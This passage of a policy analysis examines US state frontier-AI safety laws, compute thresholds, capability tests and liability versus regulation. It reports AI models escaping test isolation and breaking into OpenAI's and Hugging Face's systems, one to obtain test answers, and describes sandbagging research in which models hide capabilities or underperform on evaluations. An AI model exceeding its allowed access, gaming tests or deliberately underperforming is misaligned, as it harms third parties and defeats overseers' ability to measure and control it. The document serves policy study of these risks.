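Illinois's main addition is the audit. Its whistleblower rules look slightly weaker than California's because they omit that state's special burden of proof in retaliation cases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them stronger, citing the anonymous channel with monthly updates, but California's SB 53 already has that channel in almost the same words.

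### A plan with no pass mark

These state laws require a large developer to write a plan and follow it. They do not set a maximum acceptable likelihood of a disaster, tests that a model must pass or conditions under which a company must hold a model back.

When a law lets the attorney general sue a developer for breaking its own framework, specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. One developer might promise that two outside biologists will test every new model, and that it will not release any model that helps a beginner produce a dangerous virus. Another might promise only to consider biological risk and take appropriate measures. If the first developer uses only one biologist to meet a deadline, the attorney general can sue. The second could release a far more dangerous model, and the state would struggle to identify a promise it had broken. A company's lawyers may therefore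 advise it to promise less.

Companies can also change their frameworks. If a model failed its developer's own test, the developer could loosen the test, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days after the change. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it could legally say that it now accepts more risk.

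Publication limits this to some extent. Each developer posts its framework and test results on its website, so journalists, customers and rivals can see if it promises less than another developer, or less than it did last year. However, a developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Some redactions are clearly sensible, since nobody should publish details of a successful test on making a virus, but they remove the very evidence an outsider would need.

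The legislatures had both technical and political reasons not to set a level of acceptable risk. There is no agreed test for how much a model helps a would-be terrorist, and a test written into a statute in 2025 could have been useless a year later. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both prohibited unreasonable risk, and neither took effect in that form. CSIS observes that the modest laws that copied what leading companies already did were enacted. California's legislators acknowledged the limits of SB 53 in its findings, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

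Making existing practice compulsory still helps, because not every company followed it. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm such as bioterrorism. A law like SB 53 makes the other four explain themselves in public. It does much less about companies that already test, find something worrying and must decide whether to release the model anyway. The EU's Code does slightly more, because signatories must name a level of risk they will not exceed, although they choose that level themselves.

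### Who verifies?

SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a developer or test its models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so a developer now only has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

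The Illinois General Assembly kept the idea in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

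The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Some employers in New York City paid for a bias audit of their hiring software and then declined to post it. A frontier developer in Illinois that withheld its audit report would face a penalty of up to $1 million.

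The audit checks whether the developer followed its own plan, so it shares any weakness in that plan. An auditor can confirm that two biologists tested a model and that the right manager signed the form, but has little to examine if the plan promised only "appropriate measures". A developer with a poor plan and a dangerous model could get a clean report every year. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing for decades. The state has a right to see only a redacted version of the report, so the auditor may know more than the attorney general does.

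An annual audit should catch the simplest kind of failure, which is a company not doing what it says. No public agency now checks for that routinely. DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that Illinois had the only American AI law to require outside audits. Virginia has told officials to study a system of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check developers. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have had the federal government license and supervise such bodies.

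California has also considered private verification. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Companies would have a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors. This addresses the more basic problem that almost anyone can currently claim to be an AI auditor.

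Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should assess the most capable systems itself at first, hand the work to private assessors only when a healthy market of them exists, and keep the power to step in if they fail. Starting with government makes sense for biological and nuclear risks, where the relevant knowledge is often secret and governments hold most of it. By mid-2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But these agreements are voluntary, as is the framework for early government access that the White House set up in June after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

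A later federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. No American state has given an official that power, but the European Commission has been able since August to restrict or withdraw a model. The bill would also override some new state laws.

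### The first year

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, but the public has learned very little about incidents from it. Companies' incident reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The state's first summary is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. New York's first summary will follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Ziosi and colleagues write that over the past year models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. In the clearest example of a company informing a regulator, OpenAI disclosed a series of events in 2026 to the public and to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This doesn't show how many other companies had events they did not report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*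 contrasts OpenAI's disclosure with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events, but warns that the EU's reporting duty also has important limitations.

The wording of SB 53 explains the doubts about state law. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, gets into another company's database and copies its customer records, but nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The first three kinds of critical incident do not apply, because each requires physical injury or a catastrophe. The fourth applies only if the agent deceived its own developer to get around its controls, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that simply found an unsecured route out may not have deceived anyone. The developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report in California, New York or Illinois, since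 all three use the same four categories.

That is a poor result for a law meant mainly to produce early evidence. Catastrophes are rare, so most lessons have to come from near misses, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of them. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models voluntarily, but has no similar provision for near misses with frontier models. Until legislators widen the definition, a low total in January could mean that the models behaved well, that companies failed to report, or that the most instructive events did not count.

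## Do compute, capability or company size identify the dangerous systems?

Only companies covered by a frontier law report under it, and all three state laws start from the same threshold, 10^26 FLOP of training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is the company's own account, since Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

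Besides compute, lawmakers could measure what a model can do, how far it lags behind the best one, or how much its developer earns or spends. Each catches some things that compute misses, but also has gaps.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter. They argue that a model above the threshold deserves a closer look, and that other evidence, such as tests of the model, should then determine what precautions its developer must take.

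Supporters of compute thresholds argue that new dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first in the largest training runs, because for years developers have made models more capable by training bigger ones on more data. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, since it has to book chips in advance, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists. Large runs leave records outside the company, such as chip purchases and cloud bills, that a regulator could check.

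A compute threshold also spares small firms, because compute is expensive. The run described in the previous section, with 20,000 chips working for nearly five months, uses about 70 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million, so no university laboratory will cross the threshold unintentionally.

California's legislature had similar priorities. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, when the department reviews SB 53's definitions it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria. Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that it does worse on the third, at least while companies keep their figures secret and the state has no power to inspect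 them.

### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and danger is uncertain and changes quickly. She noted, for example, that Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out seven months earlier.

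The two models differ less in compute than in size, because Meta trained the smaller one on far more text. Llama's 15 trillion training tokens imply about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and Falcon's 3.5 trillion imply about 4 × 10^24. Llama, the better model, therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. Still, a fivefold reduction in seven months is a serious problem for a compute threshold written into a statute.

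Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on text that a larger one has written, can save much more. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Writing a trillion tokens with it takes two operations per parameter per token:

2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Training a model of 20 billion parameters on that text and another nine trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The two steps together take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the large model. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it can be much better than one trained from scratch with the same compute.

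SB 53 counts later stages of training but does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but in this example that adds only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered some distilled models.

A model can also become more capable without further training. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning before answering a question instead of a thousand, it uses about a thousand times as much compute on that question, and none of this counts towards the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the rise of such reasoning models as one reason to look for a different trigger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared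 and companies turned to reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't prove that either change caused the faster rise. The law already counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so the threshold misses only part of this shift.

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that long reasoning helps most when the underlying model is strong, and that the strongest models at any given time tend to be those that took the most compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This answer works for comparing models of the same age, but it does not help a legislature that picks a number in 2025 and wants it to mean the same thing in 2028.

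### How fast a fixed threshold decays

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that training becomes about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* page explains how researchers make this kind of estimate. They put many models on one capability scale, combine the trend with data on training compute, and work out statistically how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software. If the sixfold rate continues:

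compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 6^t

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It falls below 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, when 6^t = 10:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

So by the spring of 2028, a developer could match the capability of a model that only just meets California's definition today and stay under the EU's threshold as well as California's. Legislators would have to lower either threshold by about 14% every month to keep it at the same level of capability. Kaplan's disclosure is less surprising at this rate, because the capability that took 10^26 FLOP when California enacted SB 53, just over 14 months ago, now takes about 1.2 × 10^25.

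The sixfold figure is uncertain. The 15 months would become 25 with threefold gains and 12 with tenfold gains. The estimate also depends on knowing how much compute each model took, and Kaplan says outsiders have got this wrong for Claude. If the errors are larger for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has been improving faster than the estimate implies.

The decay may also be slower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer trying to reproduce last year's capability on a smaller budget may therefore get less than the full sixfold gain. The difference may be modest between 10^26 and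 10^25 FLOP, but the effect is a stronger reason to doubt that such models will soon cost almost nothing.

AI itself may speed up the decay. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimates properly. If the pace of efficiency gains alone doubled, the 15 months would shrink to less than eight.

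### The opposite complaint

Companies more often complain that the thresholds are too low. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that better hardware and heavy investment could put more and more developers above a fixed threshold.

The same argument has reached Washington over a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would apply from 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, as saying the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure came four days later. Most of this year's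 Claude models took less than a tenth of Sacks's figure, so raising the threshold to that level would exempt most of them.

Both complaints can be right. A start-up might train its first 10^26 FLOP model in December 2029. If the sixfold trend held until then, the model would be as capable as one that needs more than 200 times as much compute today. If the law is meant to stop people getting help with a pathogen, it should cover the start-up, however far ahead its rivals are. If the law is meant to give warning of dangers nobody has seen before, the start-up matters much less, because the leading companies will probably encounter those dangers first. A law with the first purpose needs a threshold that falls over time, while a law with the second needs one that rises as the leading models use more compute.

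*California SB 53* acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. Efficiency is improving so fast that this may happen soon.

### Does the law still cover Anthropic?

Anthropic's figures apparently include the later stages of training. They would matter less otherwise, because SB 53 counts those stages too. backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reports in *backslashN's Shortform* a clarification on social media that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

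A Claude model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total is not a frontier model under any of the three state laws, so their duties for frontier models do not apply to it.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. A developer needs just one model above the threshold to qualify, and Kaplan wrote only about "most" of the models released this year. Someone replying to backslashN's post noted that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. In that case, the company would keep its duties for those models, but other advanced models would not be covered.

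The revenue test can't close this gap, because it applies only to companies that have met the compute test. A company with $20 billion in revenue would have no obligations under SB 53 if none of its models took more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act is less vulnerable to this problem, because its threshold is lower and the European Commission can designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

California could fix much of the problem with a small change, by extending a large frontier developer's duties to any of its models that matches or exceeds its frontier models on the tests it already runs. This would cover an efficient Claude model without bringing any start-ups under the law. It would not cover a company whose models all stay below the threshold.

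### Testing for capability

If the worry is what a model can do, the obvious solution is to test for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt simulated versions of the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers' safety frameworks already name abilities that would make a model too dangerous without strong safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. A law could attach its duties to the same abilities, so that a distilled model found to have one of them would be covered however little compute it took to train.

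Good capability tests are expensive and imprecise. Suppose nine of 20 novices succeed at a task with a model's help, compared with four of 20 without it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 53 points. A company whose model scored just above a legal threshold of, say, 20 points would have a strong argument that the true effect was below it.

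Written tests cost less, but the best models now pass so many of them that the results say little about what those models cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that developers used to cite the tests their models failed as evidence of the models' limits. By early 2026, even METR's set of long tasks was becoming too easy. A model that passes every available test might be slightly or far above the danger level.

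A more basic objection, raised by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which every point represents the same increase, as every degree does on the Celsius scale. This is a problem for a law that covers models "within ten points" of the leading model, because ten points might be a trivial difference at one end of the scale and a huge one at the other. It is less of a problem for a rule about one specified ability, which only needs a pass-or-fail test.

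Capability tests are also the easiest trigger to manipulate. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted two leading models of the time to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while performing normally on general ones. They also trained models to hide such knowledge unless given a password. A dishonest company could do the same, and a careless one could get a similar result by writing poor instructions for the test or giving the model too little time. Current models can often recognise a test, so a model might also hold back without being told to. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high score is still good evidence of danger because abilities are hard to fake.

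The last problem is timing. A company can only test a model once it exists, and by then staff may already be using it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on a model's loss during training and other measurements. They would cross each limit only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A model learns by predicting text, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens.

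Loss improves when training becomes more efficient, so it reflects progress that a compute count misses. Kaplan sees advantages in it and published Anthropic's own curve in reply, but warns that using it as a limit has drawbacks. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems. Regulators would also need every company to measure loss on the same text and in the same units, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

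### Distance from the leading model

A law could also define a frontier model as any model at least as capable as the best one of 12 months earlier. Measuring the gap in months mostly avoids Lewis's objection, because officials would only have to rank models, not say how much better one is than another. The legislature would never have to update the threshold, and companies far behind the leaders would be exempt.

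The drawback is that a dangerous ability stays dangerous after it becomes common. Suppose the best model of January 2027 could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A rival that reached the same level that summer would be covered. But if a still better model had come out by the spring of 2027, a rival that reached the January level in the spring of 2028 would not be covered, although its model would be just as dangerous. A company slightly above the bar could also escape the law by waiting a few months to release its model. And since the bar depends on what competitors have done, a developer might not know when it starts training whether the law will apply.

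### Company size and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Research spending is harder to reduce than the compute used for one model, because a company must keep paying for researchers and experiments to stay at the frontier, and many of those costs remain when training becomes more efficient. Some of the most important precautions also apply to the whole company. Its computer security protects all its models, and its rules for using AI internally matter even in a year when it releases nothing.

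Identifying the right company achieves little if its duties exclude the events that matter, as one of this year's incidents illustrates. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that during internal cybersecurity tests its models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any sensible size test would cover OpenAI, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

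A spending test fails most clearly with small firms that can build on other people's work. At the sixfold rate, the $140 million training run would cost about $23 million a year later and $4 million the year after, even if chips don't get cheaper. A firm with 30 employees could pay that, or could modify a strong model whose developer had published its weights. Either way, its spending would be far below $1 billion. Large companies could try to avoid the test by reclassifying research as product development or moving it to a partner they don't formally control. SB 53's revenue test limits this kind of avoidance by counting affiliates' revenue, and a spending test would need a similar rule.

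| Trigger | When a company knows | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient and distilled models, long reasoning | Distil a larger model, or stop just below the line |
| Capability tests | After training | Abilities that nobody tests | Test badly, or let the model underperform |
| Distance from the leader | Once it can rank its model against rivals' | Old abilities that are still dangerous | Wait before releasing the model |
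| Revenue | At the end of each year | Rich start-ups with few sales | Sell through a firm outside the group |
| Research spending | At the end of each year | Small firms that copy or modify strong models | Call the research something else |

### Combining them

Bommasani and colleagues accept that every threshold is an imperfect proxy for risk. They find compute the most attractive cost-based measure but would combine it with other measures for most purposes. They also want governments to be able to adjust thresholds as the technology changes.

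How a law combines its tests matters as much as which ones it uses. If a company must meet both of two tests to be covered, it can escape by failing either, so SB 53 could miss a rich company with efficient models. If meeting one is enough, the law misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists six measures of scale, including $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million a year in AI research spending and 500 employees working on AI. To be covered, a company would also have to control AI above a capability level set by a new state commission, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. The long list makes it hard for a large company to count as small, but the capability condition would exempt it if its models scored too low on the commission's tests.

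Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter suggests a better arrangement, because false alarms do little harm if the next step is easy for companies. A legislature could set a low compute threshold, at 10^25 FLOP or less, and require companies above it only to notify the state and test for a few dangerous abilities. The expensive duties would depend on the results, but would apply automatically to companies with very large research budgets, so that the biggest developers could not avoid them by testing badly. Someone would have to check the tests, and California may soon have people to do so, because it has enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, its bills on private verifiers and AI auditors. Small firms with distilled models could still fall below even a low threshold, so the state would need a power like the European Commission's to designate them individually.

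California can soon reconsider SB 53's definitions, because the Department of Technology's first review of them is due by 1 January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years. But the department only considered public comments that arrived before 1 June, six months before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends going much further, with baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. Applied literally, that would remove the need for a threshold, but it would also bring the maker of a CV screener under rules meant for companies that build frontier models.

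## Which approach suits foreseeable harms, and which suits catastrophic ones?

A government can order companies to take specific precautions, or it can let them choose their own and make them pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine which works better. He was writing about accidents in general, but his conditions help explain why a biased CV screener and an engineered pandemic need different rules.

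### Shavell's four conditions

One condition is who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its own activity better than officials do, officials may order the wrong precautions, so it makes more sense to hold the company liable and let it choose the precautions. Two other conditions are whether the company could pay for all the harm and whether anyone is likely to sue it, because a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm has less reason to be careful. The last is administrative cost. Courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones.

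The ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm:

expected loss to society = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

expected liability of the company = 0.01 × $10 billion = $0.1 billion

The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it bears only a tenth of the expected loss. If it could halve the risk by spending $300 million, society's expected loss would fall by $500 million, so the precaution would be worth taking. But the company's expected liability would fall by only $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would not take it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and a rule that requires the precaution solves it.

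Some frontier companies are worth far more than $10 billion, but a pandemic could cost trillions. Compulsory insurance might help, because the premium would reflect the whole risk. Bommasani and colleagues mention insurance as a way to make companies give more weight to public safety. However, the insurer would need to estimate a probability that nobody knows, and to have $100 billion available to pay a claim.

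Liability for biased hiring has a different weakness, which is that employers may never be held liable. Suppose a screener's bias costs the women it wrongly rejects $2 million a year in lost pay. A large employer could afford to compensate them, but if there is only a 5% chance that anyone will detect the bias and win in court, its expected liability is $100,000. It then has no financial reason to spend $200,000 on fixing the screener.

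A legislature can correct this without telling employers how to choose their staff, either by making them keep records that would reveal the bias or by raising the damages. In theory, if an employer that lost in court had to pay 20 times the harm, its expected liability would rise to the full $2 million. Multiplying the damages adds no deterrent against a catastrophe, because the company could not pay for the original harm.

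| Condition | Biased hiring software | Large AI-enabled cyber or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | Employers and developers hold the data, but officials can measure pass rates | Developers know their models, governments know more about weapons, and nobody knows the probability |
| Can the company pay? | Usually | Often not |
| Will anyone sue? | Rarely a single applicant, more often a group or an agency | Perhaps, but the developer would blame the attacker, whom nobody may identify |
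| What does supervision cost? | A lot, with many thousands of employers | Much less, with only a few leading developers |

Three of the four conditions favour regulating catastrophic risk in advance. The exception is knowledge, since developers understand their models better than any official does. But a company can hide what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of tobacco, where the suppression of independent research limited consumers' choices and weakened attempts to protect them, though they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. Their example is a reason to require developers to disclose what they know and let outsiders check it. A state can impose that requirement more easily than it can design the precautions itself.

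For hiring, the conditions favour liability, supported by duties to test and keep records. This fits Shavell's general conclusion that governments should rely mainly on liability to control ordinary accidents, but directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. He also found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that using both is generally better than relying on one, because regulators know too little to set precautions perfectly and liability leaves companies with too little at stake.

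### Learning from mistakes

When a harm is frequent, a legislature can also find out whether its rules work. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to a retailer each year, and its screener passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women. A new law requires the retailer to test for bias, and the next year the gap falls from five points to two. Chance alone would rarely change the gap by more than two points, so the three-point improvement is probably real. If the gap had not changed, the legislature could have tried something else.

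Now suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The probability of ten years without one would be:

without the law: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

with the law: 0.995^10 ≈ 95%

A decade without a catastrophe is almost as likely whether or not the law works, so it provides very little evidence of the law's effect. Nearly 300 years without a catastrophe would be needed to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%, and the technology would change within a few years.

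Mistakes in regulating foreseeable harms are also easier to correct than mistakes in regulating catastrophic ones. If a hiring rule is too weak, some people lose jobs that they should have got, but the legislature can strengthen the rule and compensate them, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is irreversible. It does not justify every precaution, because the harm done by an unnecessary one can also go unnoticed. For example, no statistics record a medical discovery that a company never made because of a badly designed rule.

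Governments can act on evidence before a disaster happens. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode. Governments can also learn from near misses and from tests for dangerous capabilities.

Cyberattacks show that the line between foreseeable and catastrophic harms is not always sharp. Criminals attack businesses every day, so insurers and police have years of records. An attack that shut down a country's electricity for a month would be unprecedented, but it might use some of the same techniques. Records of small attacks can therefore reveal whether AI is making attackers more effective, but not how likely the worst case is.

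### The argument for regulating use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that judging whether a model is safe usually requires knowing where and how people will use it. They focus mainly on deliberate misuse.

One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email's text may be ordinary. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that writes the email never receives. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites are better defences, and work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

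Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Much of the information is already on the internet, and an attacker must still obtain materials, grow the organism without being infected and find a way to spread it. Most questions along the way are about ordinary biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to medical researchers. They therefore want regulators to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or older software.

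They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful in any context, so a developer should train its model to refuse to make them. A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* calls the original claim too sweeping. It accepts that many safeguards belong in the product or the place where people use it, but argues that some work best in the model and that deciding which takes careful judgement.

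In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued that resilience, society's ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it, is the most neglected defence and "must become central". A hospital with good backups can survive a cyberattack, and better ventilation slows an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Kapoor and his colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, rules that make a few developers withhold an ability may only delay attackers' access to it.

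Resilience also requires care about where organisations rely on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Use-based rules suit this problem well, because the same model is much more dangerous when used in a power station's controls than when used to plan its canteen menus.

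### The argument for regulating capability

A developer may sell one model to thousands of companies. If the model will help anyone attack a water company's control system, every product that relies on it may have the same fault, and most of the firms selling those products can't retrain the model. Making the developer fix the fault is usually cheaper than expecting thousands of customers to guard against it.

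Rules on use also require somebody to foresee the use, because a legislature cannot list a use before anyone has discovered that a model is capable of it. The policy researchers Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, described one meaning of "frontier" as models that "push into the unknown". They therefore suggested starting with rules that help the government learn what the most advanced models can do, such as a register of large models.

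The other argument is that product safety rules may apply too late. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposed policies ignored the realities of building powerful AI safely. Product safety law normally requires products to be safe before they are sold, but a model could do harm while its developer is testing it, or a foreign government could steal it before release.

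These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask where the safeguards should be, while supporters of capability rules ask which company should have duties and when. A law can apply to a developer because its model is powerful and still require safeguards outside the model, such as watching for customers who misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

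### What the cyber tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has provided some of the best recent evidence on capability. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no way in left on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

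The result does not mean that a member of the public could do the same to a real company, because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. But the attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, much less than a skilled human team would charge.

This is strong evidence for paying attention to models. The danger grew because a developer built a better model, although nobody had changed what they used AI for. A law that listed uses would have had no new use to cover. The evidence also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 examples. They described the marginal risk from openly available models that find software flaws as low, but they were judging much weaker models, and their method would now give a different answer for the best ones. They had also recommended testing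 whether AI could automate a complex cyberattack, to give defenders early warning, and AISI does much of this testing.

However, the best immediate response lies mostly outside the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. OpenAI can keep its own safeguards on, but not those of a rival whose model reaches the same level next year.

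The evidence on biological weapons is less direct than the evidence on cyberattacks, because a simulated network is much closer to a real cyberattack than a written test is to a real biological one. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Newer models are much more capable. But a good score on virology questions does not show that a beginner could grow and spread a virus, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the hard part.

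### Harm before release

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. In OpenAI's case, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test it was taking, according to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

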